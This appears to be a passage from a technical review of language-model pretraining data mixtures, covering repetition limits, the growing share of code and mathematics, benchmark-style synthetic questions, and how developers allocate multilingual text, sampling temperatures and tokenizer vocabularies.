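$$w_i \le \frac{k\,U_i}{D}$$

If a run of 30 trillion tokens has 0.3 trillion unique tokens of mathematics to draw on, Microsoft's cap of eight passes limits mathematics to 8% of the mixture. Chen and colleagues built the same kind of limit into their search and found that it changed the chosen weights considerably without lowering performance. Such a limit prevents extreme repetition but wouldn't catch a source full of near-duplicates, because each one is counted as new text in $U_i$.

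Finally, Microsoft AI trained a few of the best candidates with about 2.8 times as much computation as in the global search, and the same candidate came out best. This is a weak test of whether it would still be best at full scale. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, 2.8 times the computation allows a model only 1.7 times as large, while going from 5 to 23 billion active parameters, the increase that reversed the earlier ranking, takes about 21 times.

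The two older 23-billion runs could provide a much harder test of Microsoft AI's current method without any new large-scale training. The company could train a series of small models of increasing size on those two mixtures, up to 5 billion active parameters, and use the method to predict which mixture would do better on STEM text after 20 trillion tokens. The company already knows the result, so a wrong prediction would show that the method can still miss a reversal of this kind.

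## The growing share of science, mathematics and code

Technical text makes up a much larger share of pretraining data than it used to. Code accounted for 4.5% of LLaMA's tokens in 2023 and 54.6% of MAI-Base-1's in 2026. The amount of code rose 260-fold, from 63 billion tokens to 16.4 trillion, while the total number of tokens rose 21-fold. But developers categorize text differently, so the published shares overstate the shift in some cases and hide it in others.

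### What the shares include

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's mixture was 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, the training documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, lists about 14% code and another 2% web pages about code. The table compares these figures with four other mixtures. For K2-Horizon, the table uses the web-heavy candidate because the final mixture differs from it by only about four percentage points.

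| Model | Code | Science and mathematics | Where the developer counts other technical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.5% (papers only) | Web pages, Stack Exchange |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 17% | 25% (includes "reasoning") | General knowledge |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | about 16% | at least 2% (academic text) | Mathematics, web pages, synthetic questions |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 25.0% | 12.7% (mathematics only) | Web pages, synthetic "behaviours" |
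| Beam (2026) | 35.5% | 23.9% | Multilingual web pages |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 54.6% | 21.2% | Very little elsewhere |

LLaMA's categories describe where a text came from, so a web page about calculus is counted as web text, not mathematics. Its labelled technical sources (GitHub, arXiv and Stack Exchange) make up 9% of its data. Mathematics, code and other science made up about 9% of the English web text that Reflection AI started with. If LLaMA's web pages had the same proportion, they would raise its technical share to about 17%. The true figure is probably lower. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also summarises LLaMA's data, Meta filtered Common Crawl by its similarity to Wikipedia, which would have made pages full of code or equations less likely to be kept.

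Microsoft AI and Reflection sort their data by subject, so a French science dataset counts as science in Microsoft's table, not as multilingual text. On this basis, code, science and mathematics make up 76% of MAI-Base-1's mixture and 59% of Beam's, compared with a generous estimate of 17% for LLaMA. The two newer models have similar shares of science and mathematics and differ mainly in how they divide the rest between code and general web pages.

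About 4.5 trillion of Microsoft AI's 7.4 trillion unique code tokens come from commits, which are records of single changes to a project. Another 1.26 trillion come from ordinary source files, and 1.19 trillion come from pull requests, in which programmers propose and discuss changes. Each commit example begins with the affected files as they were before the change, but the model is trained to predict only the change itself. If Microsoft's token counts include those earlier files, as its description suggests, code makes up less than 54.6% of the text the model learned to predict. For example, if the earlier files account for a third of the code tokens, the share would be about 45%.

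The K2-Horizon figure combines 13.4% source code with 11.6% programming tasks and solutions, much of it English reasoning about programs. The Institute of Foundation Models also counts arXiv and PubMed papers and a large mathematics collection as web text, so its 12.7% figure for science and mathematics understates how much of both the model was trained on.

Few developers publish figures for their mixtures. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), which collected the mixtures of several open-weight models, found no proportions for Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It lists 3% code for Falcon, a model from LLaMA's generation. Large code shares are not universal among recent models either, since A.X K2 used only about 10%. Developers that want coding agents use the highest shares. Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agentic work, and Microsoft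 gave coding tests half the weight when it chose its mixture.

### Recovering technical text

The usual web filters penalise equations and code, so a developer that wants this much technical text has to keep those filters from removing it. Reflection AI tested the standard filters on the technical web pages in its final mixture and found that they would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the mathematics, code and science sets, about 1.8 trillion in total.

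That is 13% of Beam's unique tokens. The three sets must hold 2.0 to 2.3 trillion tokens for these percentages to be consistent, so a standard pipeline would have kept less than half a trillion. Beam trained on 14.1 trillion tokens of code and science, going through the unique text 2.2 times on average. Without the recovered pages, the same budget would have needed 3.1 passes. By the estimates above, the extra repetition would raise loss only slightly, so the recovered pages probably matter more for the subjects they cover than for their volume. Reflection's figure counts text that its own filters approved and doesn't measure the text's effect on a model.

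Reflection's sorting by subject, which protects such pages, used three small classifiers, one each for mathematics, code and other science. Reflection checked the scores in that order and assigned each page to the first subject whose score passed a threshold. A page on numerical methods in Python could therefore count as mathematics even if it was mostly code, which is another reason to treat small differences between published shares with caution.

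Microsoft AI also classified its science pages by educational value and by level, from school to graduate study. Its section-by-section extractor, described above, first converted equations from their different web encodings into one form and treated each equation block and code block as a separate unit. This produced 680 billion tokens of English science, including 76 billion related to mathematics. It also produced 760 billion tokens in other languages, including 58 billion of good mathematics.

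Those 134 billion tokens of web mathematics are less than half of Microsoft's mathematics pool of about 300 billion. The rest had to come from sources such as PDFs and books. Microsoft collected about 10 billion PDFs, kept 620 million for transcription, and had 3.65 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. That is more than twice as much as the science pipeline recovered from web pages, though many of the PDFs are about other subjects. Microsoft sorted the educational PDFs by subject and level so it could weight a graduate textbook differently from a school worksheet.

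In controlled experiments, Reflection AI found that improving the transcription quality of its PDF text gave gains comparable to increasing the amount of text, with the largest effects on mathematics and science. Adding more good documents kept helping across the range it tested. Textbooks and papers also contain hazardous scientific material, which requires separate filters.

Some developers have models write worked solutions when human-written text runs out. The Institute of Foundation Models turned its 250 million mathematics problems into 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions, 0.57 trillion of study guides and 1.5 trillion of dialogues. The total of about 3.3 trillion tokens is 11 times the size of Microsoft's whole mathematics pool and averages about 13,000 tokens per problem. These tokens repeat the same problems, and often the same solutions, in different forms, so they provide a lot of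 practice in reasoning but much less variety of mathematics.

The institute also tried to add examples of recovering from a mistake, which finished solutions lack. One model played a student and another played a tutor who knew the final answer but could not reveal it. In 50% to 80% of the dialogues, the tutor accepted the student's first attempt, so most contain no correction. Lowering the tutor model's reasoning effort produced longer exchanges, but the institute did not check whether the student had made mistakes or the tutor had failed to recognise correct answers.

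Reflection AI reserved model-written material for mid-training and tied it more closely to sources. Its pipeline for research papers takes a derivation, supplies the necessary context without the result, and asks for the missing steps. It then checks the answer against the published result. Other pipelines turn technical passages into tutorials, or combine related ideas into problems with several dependent steps. Reflection compared answers with the sources where it could and ran code or numerical checks. It also measured how often the model could already solve each problem, and preferred problems that were hard but solvable for the model.

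### Whether code improves other reasoning

Pretraining on code helps coding agents, and it may also improve a model's reasoning about other subjects, because programs are precise, have long chains of dependent steps and break if one step is wrong. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that code in pretraining significantly improves performance on other tasks, citing experiments that started from a model already trained on code. In the experiments on scarce data described earlier, adding Python also stretched a limited supply of natural-language text to about twice its size. These results support including code, but they don't show that it should make up half the mixture.

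In the physics test that Microsoft AI ran on its small models, mentioned above, more web mathematics and more web science lowered the loss on worked solutions to graduate-level problems, as more PDFs did, but more code did not help.

The shares in a mixture add up to 100%, so more code means less of everything else, and a source can appear to have no effect when it is about as useful as the text it replaces. The test shows that code was no better for physics than the rest of the mixture, and clearly worse than text about physics and mathematics, but it doesn't show that code taught the models nothing. The measure may also miss some of the benefit, because predicting a written solution depends heavily on knowing the notation and the standard formulas, whereas any general skill from code would show up mainly when the model has to find the solution itself.

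Results from Microsoft's two 23-billion-parameter models suggest the opposite, since the model trained on the code-heavy mixture did better even on scientific text. The physics test can't show whether code itself was the reason, because its models were smaller than the size at which this reversal appeared.

The benefit of subject text itself is much better established, as Minerva's gain on school mathematics shows. But such gains can be narrow. The Institute of Foundation Models predicted that the maths-heavy mixture would lead only on the two mathematics benchmarks. If training on mathematics greatly improved general reasoning, that mixture should also have been predicted to lead on some of the other reasoning tests.

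### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Technical text may pay off mainly after pretraining. Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code rewards correct answers, so the model first has to produce some. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

At $p = 0.1\%$ this is 1.6%, so training on that problem will almost never produce anything to reward. At $p = 5\%$ it is 56%. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 5% would hardly change a benchmark score, but it would make a useless training problem useful. A pretraining evaluation can therefore miss much of what technical text contributes.

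*OctoThinker* (2025) tested this idea by trying to turn Llama into a good starting point for large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers first mid-trained the model at a constant learning rate to improve its mathematical reasoning steadily. They then lowered the rate in several branches, each with different data, to produce different styles of reasoning. Because all branches start from the same checkpoint, differences after reinforcement learning can be traced to this short final stage of data. The researchers concluded that mid-training makes further reinforcement learning more productive. The design works well for comparing late mixtures but provides little evidence about the share of technical text in the trillions of tokens before them.

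The experiments by Akter and colleagues on worked solutions in pretraining, described above, support the same conclusion, but such solutions don't seem to be essential at larger scale. MAI-Base-1 had not trained on any model-generated reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its technical text was all written by humans and made up 90% of its mid-training mixture. Microsoft AI reports that the finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects.

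No control run shows how much of that depended on the heavy technical share. Microsoft's two 23-billion-parameter models don't settle this, because the reversal was in their loss on scientific text, not in their scores after reinforcement learning. A developer could run a smaller, affordable version of the experiment by mid-training copies of one checkpoint with 20%, 35% and 50% science and mathematics, then giving them all the same reinforcement learning.

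### Questions grown from benchmarks

Some of the newest technical data is modelled on benchmark questions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA took questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks, but not the test portions, and had models write new ones with a similar structure, subject, difficulty and answer format. The new questions include both multiple-choice and open-ended ones, and many of the answers include an explanation.

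To test the value of this data, NVIDIA included it in the mixture and continued training a base model for 100 billion tokens. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores.

| Test | Without the questions | With them | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 30.8 | 41.9 | 11.1 | 16% |
| Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 | 1.9 | 7% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 64.8 | 66.6 | 1.8 | 5% |
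| Commonsense, average | 72.9 | 74.5 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 2% |

The GPQA gain stands out, but the estimate is imprecise. The two scores correspond to 61 and 83 correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 4.8 points for the difference. The gain is probably real, but the results are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

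It is also unclear what the model learned. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing gives 25%. If the model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 30.8% means it can answer about 8% of them, and 41.9% means about 22%. The extra data would then have nearly tripled the number of graduate-level questions the model could answer, which is a large gain in knowledge for a short continuation of training.

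Familiarity with the format could produce the same gain. In its main evaluation, NVIDIA has the base model write out its reasoning and then compares the final answer with the correct one. A model that writes aimlessly or never selects a letter gets no credit, even on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. If 26% of the first model's answers had been unusable and none of the second's, that alone would explain the rise from 30.8% to 41.9%.

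The MMLU-Pro result is evidence against such a simple explanation. That test is also multiple-choice, and the first model already scored 64.8% on it, so it could evidently read options and give an answer. The new questions may instead have taught problem-solving skills, such as working through a hard science problem before choosing an answer, or eliminating plausible wrong options. K2-Horizon's mid-training fits this explanation because it raised the GPQA Diamond score far more than the MMLU score. A base model seems to have much of the knowledge needed for GPQA before it can use it.

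Mathematics scores hardly changed, perhaps because the model was already close to the maximum score on those tests. NVIDIA's data could also add less in mathematics because its mixtures already contained many worked solutions.

NVIDIA used similar methods for Nemotron 3 Super. It reports that one model wrote about 3.5 million multiple-choice questions based on the additional training questions that come with MMLU, and another solved each question several times to find the majority answer. Another dataset has about 15 million Python problems built from a list of concepts that NVIDIA drew from HumanEval, a popular coding test. These problems cover the same concepts as the test, so a higher HumanEval score is weaker evidence of general programming ability. A search for copied text would not detect this overlap, because the problems do not copy the test's questions.

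The effect of benchmark-style training questions matters most when comparing models. Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model scored 50.0% on GPQA, 6.6 points above the best of four rivals in NVIDIA's evaluation, but the measured effect of those training questions is larger than that lead. Two checks would help separate knowledge from practice. NVIDIA could rewrite the GPQA questions without options and grade the answers by content, and it could give both versions of the model the same post-training. If the gap between the versions disappeared after post-training, the model had mostly learned from the benchmark-style questions what it would have learned in post-training anyway.

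### What a technical mixture gives up

Because the token budget is limited, adding code means leaving out other text. Microsoft chose a heavy share of code even though it had more prose available. It went through its code more than twice while leaving 3.6 trillion tokens of web text and 1.3 trillion of general PDF text unused. Using Beam's share of code would have freed 5.7 trillion tokens, enough to include all the unused text once.

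In absolute terms, MAI-Base-1 still trained on a lot of general text. Its 4.5 trillion tokens of web pages are more than three times LLaMA's entire token budget. But the model lost whatever the unused text would have added. The small-model experiments of Microsoft and of Ye and colleagues, described above, show this kind of loss, since better prediction of code came with worse prediction of ordinary text.

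Finished models show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. The table compares Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model with the four rivals NVIDIA tested: DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Range of the four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.0 | 57.6–68.4 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 31.8–43.4 |
| MMLU | 89.1 | 86.5–87.8 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 90.5 | 88.9–90.9 |
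| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 83.8 | 84.8–85.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.3 | 82.1–85.2 |

Nemotron leads by a wide margin on technical tests and comes last on two commonsense tests, PIQA and WinoGrande. The PIQA gap is small enough to be noise, but the WinoGrande gap is larger. Technical text is only one possible cause of the low scores, since the models also differ in design and training. About half of Nemotron's broad phase was web text, so its mixture was much less technical than MAI-Base-1's. The benchmark-style questions are an unlikely cause, because they raised the commonsense average in NVIDIA's experiment.

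K2-Horizon's flagship has a similar profile. After mid-training, it scored highest on the 2026 AIME among the five models the institute compared, but lowest on MMLU, at 89.5% against 89.7% to 92.8% for the other four. Here too, the other models differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mixture.

Developers take some precautions. Reflection AI devoted 10% of the first stage of mid-training to good pretraining text, to preserve what the model already knew, and another 15% to general knowledge. Microsoft AI built a collection of well-written long articles, which it found through magazines and sites that recommend good reading. When Microsoft AI chose its mixture, however, general knowledge counted for only 10% of the target, so a mixture could score a fair amount lower on general knowledge and still be chosen if it scored a little higher on coding.

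The effect on writing is the least understood of these drawbacks. The benchmarks in these comparisons test short answers, correct programs or solutions to problems, and a model can do well on all of them with dull or clumsy prose. A lower loss on novels or essays would show that a model predicts such text better, but not that readers would prefer its writing. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in their share of technical text, give them the same post-training and have people compare their writing blind. None of the developers discussed here has published such a test.

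## The multilingual share

Text in languages other than English shares a limited token budget with code and mathematics. Developers usually report the number of languages, which doesn't show how much text in each language a model is trained on. The Qwen Team went from 29 languages and dialects in Qwen2.5 to 119 in Qwen3, but its description of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens doesn't give the share for any of them. A language would count once whether it made up 0.01% of those tokens (3.6 billion) or 5% (1.8 trillion).

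### Language counts and token shares

The multilingual shares that developers publish are often small. General multilingual text makes up 1.6% of MAI-Base-1's main mixture, or about 0.5 trillion tokens, and 5% of Beam's, or about 1.2 trillion. Microsoft AI counts foreign-language science as science, so the 1.6% is an undercount. A single pass through the company's 760 billion tokens of foreign-language science web text would add 2.5 percentage points.

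Some European projects devote much more of their budget to languages other than English. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) describes a dataset of 6 trillion tokens, only 41.7% of it English. Prelude 9B, an experimental model from the EU-funded OpenEuroLLM project, has a budget of 10 trillion tokens and covers 36 languages, including every official EU language.

OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude's data in two ways. Its project page, *Prelude 9B*, gives the mixture as about 80% English and 20% other languages, while the model card gives the 80% as English, code and mathematics together. The card is probably more accurate, since the project page also mentions code and mathematics but gives no separate share for them. English prose would therefore make up less than 80%, though neither page gives its exact share. The other 20% is about 2 trillion tokens, or an average of 57 billion for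 each of the 35 languages besides English.

A developer can also concentrate on one language. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German-funded model with 3.2 billion active parameters. German made up 7.2% of its first 20 trillion training tokens and 15.3% of the next 6.6 trillion, for a total of about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 9% of the run. Soofi S was therefore trained on more German than Prelude's budget allows for all its other languages combined.

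Multilingual text is plentiful overall but very unevenly spread across languages. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) presents an open collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. FineWeb2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, has about 1 trillion tokens of Russian but only 25 billion of Hindi. Open datasets can fall short even for German. Hartel and Dürr, in *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*, report that the company Aleph Alpha wanted 4 trillion German tokens and found 1.94 trillion in open datasets, so it filtered or generated the rest itself.

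### Temperature sampling

If a developer samples each language in proportion to its available text, the small ones almost disappear. The usual correction is temperature sampling, which raises each language's token count $n_i$ to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before calculating the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the shares stay proportional to the supply, and with $\alpha = 0$ every language gets the same share. The temperature is $1/\alpha$, so a higher temperature makes the shares more equal.

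Suppose one language has 990 billion tokens, another has 10 billion, and the run uses 1 trillion. The last column below applies the formula for repeated text from Muennighoff and colleagues, with their original constant.

| $\alpha$ | Small language's share | Tokens supplied | Passes | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 91 billion | 9.1 | 73 billion |
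| 0.3 | 20.1% | 201 billion | 20.1 | 119 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 500 billion | 50 | 158 billion |

The first increase in the small language's share is a good trade for that language, but each later one brings less. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0 takes 299 billion tokens from the large language and gives the small one the equivalent of only 38 billion new tokens. The bottom rows of the table overstate the small language's gain because the formula leaves out the harm from overfitting.

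With a cap of eight passes, like Microsoft AI's, the small language in this example could supply at most 80 billion tokens, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Droste and colleagues slightly exceeded eight passes for one German source, repeating the best tenth of a web collection 8.4 times in the first phase. For the second phase, they switched to a newer version of the collection, which added new text.

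### Why some languages need more tokens

Token counts also depend on how efficiently the tokenizer encodes each language. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until it reaches its planned size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens. A Thai character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so a five-character Thai word can become as many as 15 tokens if the tokenizer has learned no merges for Thai.

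Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, measured the effects of a vocabulary poorly suited to the text at Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops. They extended a 65,000-token vocabulary to 128,000 by learning further token merges from multilingual text. The table shows the ratio of old to new token counts for the same text, and the estimated speed of generating that text on a phone with the new vocabulary, relative to the old.

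| Language | Old token count ÷ new | Relative speed on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 4.00 | 3.62 |
| Bengali | 3.35 | 3.03 |
| Vietnamese | 2.59 | 2.35 |
| Hindi | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| Arabic | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| English | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Liquid AI expanded its model's vocabulary to 128,000 tokens. Before the change, Thai text took almost four times as long to generate, and a Thai document filled four times as much of the model's input. The larger vocabulary made English 9% slower, because the model has to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. Liquid AI did not expand it to 256,000 tokens because that would have reduced the speed per token on a phone by 37%.

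A large vocabulary also takes up parameters. Prelude's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and the two tables that link them to the rest of the network contain 2.1 billion of the model's 9.1 billion parameters. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, tables of this size would be a very small share of the total.

Tokenizers distort published language shares. If one language needs four times as many tokens per sentence as another, the same share of the mixture contains a quarter as much text in that language. FineWeb2 has more Hindi documents than Bengali ones (22.1 million against 15.2 million), but a Llama tokenizer turns the Hindi into 25 billion tokens and the Bengali into 39 billion. The Bengali pages may be longer, but much of the difference probably comes from the tokenizer.

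### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers have long observed that a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as its developers add more of them, an effect they call the curse of multilinguality. The traditional explanation is that the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. Another possible cause is that, with a fixed token budget, every added language leaves fewer tokens for the others. A third is that the text for smaller languages is often worse, so a broader mixture may contain more bad text.

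Training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another, because the model can reuse grammar, facts and reasoning. *ATLAS* (2025), a scaling study of both effects, covers more than 400 languages and measures transfer among 38. Its scaling law describes the trade-off between adding languages and maintaining performance for a given number of parameters. Across different sampling ratios, transfer between two languages depended on their similarity. The study therefore treats capacity as a constraint that a developer can plan for when choosing a model's size.

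*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) instead attributes much of the loss to poor data. It comes from Datology AI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The company trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. It compared its own curated text with random samples from DCLM and FineWeb2, which it calls "uncurated" although both collections had already been heavily filtered.

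| Data that Datology AI curated | Tests | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Other language | 3.9% |
| English and the other language | Other language | 16.9% |
| The other language, with English already curated | English | 1.2% |

Better English text improved results in every language except Bengali, and the gains were larger for languages close to English. They averaged 8.6% for Spanish, French and German, and 3.9% for Hindi and Arabic. Better text in the second language also raised the English score in 12 of the 13 language pairs. But curating the second language's own text had by far the largest effect on its results.

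These experiments are good evidence that data quality matters, but they don't test the curse of multilinguality directly. All the models were the same size and trained on two languages in the same split, so they can't show what happens when a developer adds a tenth or fiftieth language. Better data could raise every score, yet scores could still fall just as much as languages are added. A direct test would train models on 2, 10 and 50 languages, with the same number of tokens per language, once with ordinary text and once with curated text. If poor data quality were the main cause of the decline, the decline would mostly disappear in the models trained on curated text.

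Datology AI then trained larger models on a general mixture that included all 13 languages. The languages' combined share rose from 5% of the first 650 billion tokens to 10% of the next 250 billion and 20% of the last 100 billion, for an overall share of 7.75%, or about 6 billion tokens per language. The models matched or beat open models trained with 4 to 10 times as much compute. That comparison excludes the large amount of computation used to generate the more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens in the full dataset.

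*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), a study from outside the company, supports the claim about quality. It reports that models trained on FineWeb2 data selected by a classifier-based filter matched the unfiltered baseline with as little as 15% of the tokens.

Soofi S provides evidence from a much longer run. It has the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano, whose mixture was 5% multilingual text. On average, Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher than that model in German (85.3 against 80.7) and 0.6 points higher in English. Droste and colleagues conclude that more German need not harm English. However, they also changed the web text, academic text and synthetic data, and those changes may have offset any harm. Some English scores fell slightly, including factual recall (by 1.3 points).

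### Marco-MoE's four phases

A developer can also add capacity without adding much computation per token. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba's international commerce division. The larger, Marco-Mini, has 17.3 billion parameters but uses 0.86 billion for each token. The developers built it from copies of parts of Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model, and trained it on another 5.1 trillion tokens in four phases.

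The first two phases covered English and 19 other languages. After 4.1 trillion tokens, the developers added Bengali, Czech, Urdu, Kazakh, Greek, Romanian, Hungarian, Nepali and Azerbaijani. The non-English shares below are sums of the published dataset weights. The last three columns give average scores at the end of each phase.

| Phase | Tokens | Non-English data | English | General multilingual | Cultural and regional |
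|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 trillion | 30% | 59.4 | 40.6 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 trillion | 30% | 63.5 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 trillion | 62% | 63.7 | 50.3 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 trillion | 88% | 63.7 | 52.1 | 65.0 |

Non-English text makes up about 39% of the whole run. The largest gain in multilingual performance came in the second phase, although the share of non-English text did not change. The developers also lowered the learning rate, doubled the share of Chinese and added more reasoning data in that phase, and any of these changes could have helped.

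The third and fourth phases are more informative about language shares. English scores held steady while the share of English, code and mathematics fell from 70% to 12%, but this is weak evidence against interference because the learning rate had already dropped to about a fiftieth of its peak. A lower learning rate slows both the forgetting of English and the learning of new languages.

Marco-Mini may have recovered and improved existing knowledge of the nine languages, because its parent came from the Qwen3 family, which Alibaba had trained on 119 languages and dialects. The developers report no run with all 29 languages from the beginning, so it is unclear from the scores whether adding nine of them late helped or hurt. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about this kind of staging. According to Datology AI, Choi and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers start with well-resourced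 languages, while in 2025 Foroutan and colleagues found no tangible benefit.

The finished Marco-Mini compares well with Qwen3-4B, scoring 63.7 against 63.3 in English, 50.9 against 48.3 on the general multilingual tests, and 65.0 against 65.6 on the cultural and regional ones. The 50.9 is from the main comparison and differs from the 52.1 reported at the end of the fourth phase. Marco-Mini used less than a fifth as much computation in training, apparently including the training of its parent, but it needs over four times as much memory for its parameters.

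In a second version, Jiang and colleagues restarted from the end of the second phase and added 35 languages, for a total of 64, training on 1.4 trillion more tokens instead of 1 trillion. The English score fell from 63.7 to 63.6 and the cultural and regional average from 65.0 to 64.7. More than doubling the number of languages therefore lowered these scores very little, at least late in a run and in a model with many spare parameters. The developers also found that related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, tend to use the same experts, while Thai and Hebrew use more distinctive ones. This fits their view that experts reduce interference, but they did not run the same expansion on a model without experts, which would be the natural control.

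### Adding a language to a finished vocabulary

Liquid AI's late expansion was different because its new vocabulary contained tokens the model had never seen. Smith and colleagues initialized each new token's embedding as the average of the embeddings of the old tokens it corresponds to. They first trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 400 billion.

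Switching vocabularies lowered the model's average score on eight tests by 5.8 points. The first stage recovered 4.8 of those points, and the second raised the average to 3.6 points above its original level. The table shows results on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Language | Before | After the switch | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 47.4 |
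| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 39.6 |
| Spanish | 57.5 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 53.2 |

Scores rose most in the languages that the old vocabulary encoded badly and held steady in the others. The model had already trained on 35 trillion tokens, so it could evidently still improve in these languages very late in training. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the vocabulary, because the full model also trained on another 400 billion tokens of a more multilingual mixture.

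When Liquid AI replaced that mixture with mostly English text in the second stage, the model got stuck repeating itself much more often. Its score on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, fell from 61.2 to 28.4, and its score on an English mathematics test fell from 61.8 to 27.0. However, its score on multilingual multiple-choice questions rose from 43.8 to 48.3.

In those multiple-choice tests, a program compares the probabilities the model gives each option, so the model never has to write a sentence. A developer that relied on these tests would have chosen the broken model. Datology AI's evaluation has the same weakness, because all of its multilingual tests compare fixed answers. Its results show that curated data helps models recognise correct answers in 13 languages, but not that the models write those languages well.

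### Translated and synthetic text

Machine translation can supply text that a language lacks, and developers now use it on a large scale. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, reports that the MultiSynt project generated trillions of multilingual tokens in six months and tested them on small models. Soofi S trained on some of MultiSynt's German translations, along with a translated collection of English web text.

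The choice of text to translate matters. Datology AI added translations to the training data of small Hindi, Bengali and Arabic models. Translations of random English pages improved results only marginally, while translations of pages that a quality classifier had rated highly improved them by 5.1%. The company's full curation for each language worked better than either.

Marco-MoE tested translated questions and answers by training Qwen3-4B for another 100 billion tokens on a mixture that was half translations. The average score on Belebele, a reading test, was 83.5, compared with 82.2 when the model trained on web text alone. The gain was 1.6 points for Dutch, 3.7 for Bengali and 4.2 for Kazakh. Part of the improvement may come from the question format, which ordinary web pages lack, because Belebele also consists of questions about a passage.

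In a similar test, training on translated science and mathematics raised the MGSM score from 60 to 76 in Japanese and from 62.4 to 67.6 in Bengali. The English score also rose, from 82.0 to 88.4, so some of the improvement must have come from additional training on mathematics rather than from translation. Japanese gained about ten points more than English, and that difference is a better estimate of what the translations added for Japanese than the full gain. Bengali gained slightly less than English.

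Text translated from English also keeps the subjects its English-speaking authors chose. A Turkish translation of an American web page teaches a model Turkish vocabulary but little about Turkish law or history. To fill this gap, Jiang and colleagues used one language model to select web pages rich in local culture and another to write multiple-choice questions about regional topics. With 10 billion tokens of this material, the score on a Turkish school-subject test rose from 60.1 to 64.0, and on an Indonesian one from 60.1 to 61.2. These tests are also multiple-choice, so practice with the format may again explain part of the gain.

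### Using English knowledge in other languages

A small multilingual share would matter less if models could use what they learn in English when answering in other languages. Datology AI's results suggest that they can to some extent, because better English text improved scores in 12 of 13 other languages. An earlier comparison by OpenEuroLLM (2025) on a translated version of MMLU supports this. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, compared poorly with models trained on English alone, even though its training included the test's languages and used more computation.

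The Soofi S report shows more clearly what transfers, by comparing four models on the same benchmarks. Olmo 3 was trained mostly on English, while Apertus 70B is one of the European models that, according to Droste and colleagues, put openness and language coverage ahead of frontier capability.

| Test | Olmo 3 32B | Nemotron 3 Nano | Soofi S | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro in English | 47.4 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 37.5 |
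| MMLU-Pro in German | 38.0 | 47.1 | 49.4 | 34.0 |
| School mathematics in German | 77.4 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 62.6 |
| Everyday physical knowledge in German | 67.4 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 86.4 |
| Likely continuations in German | 38.5 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 68.6 |

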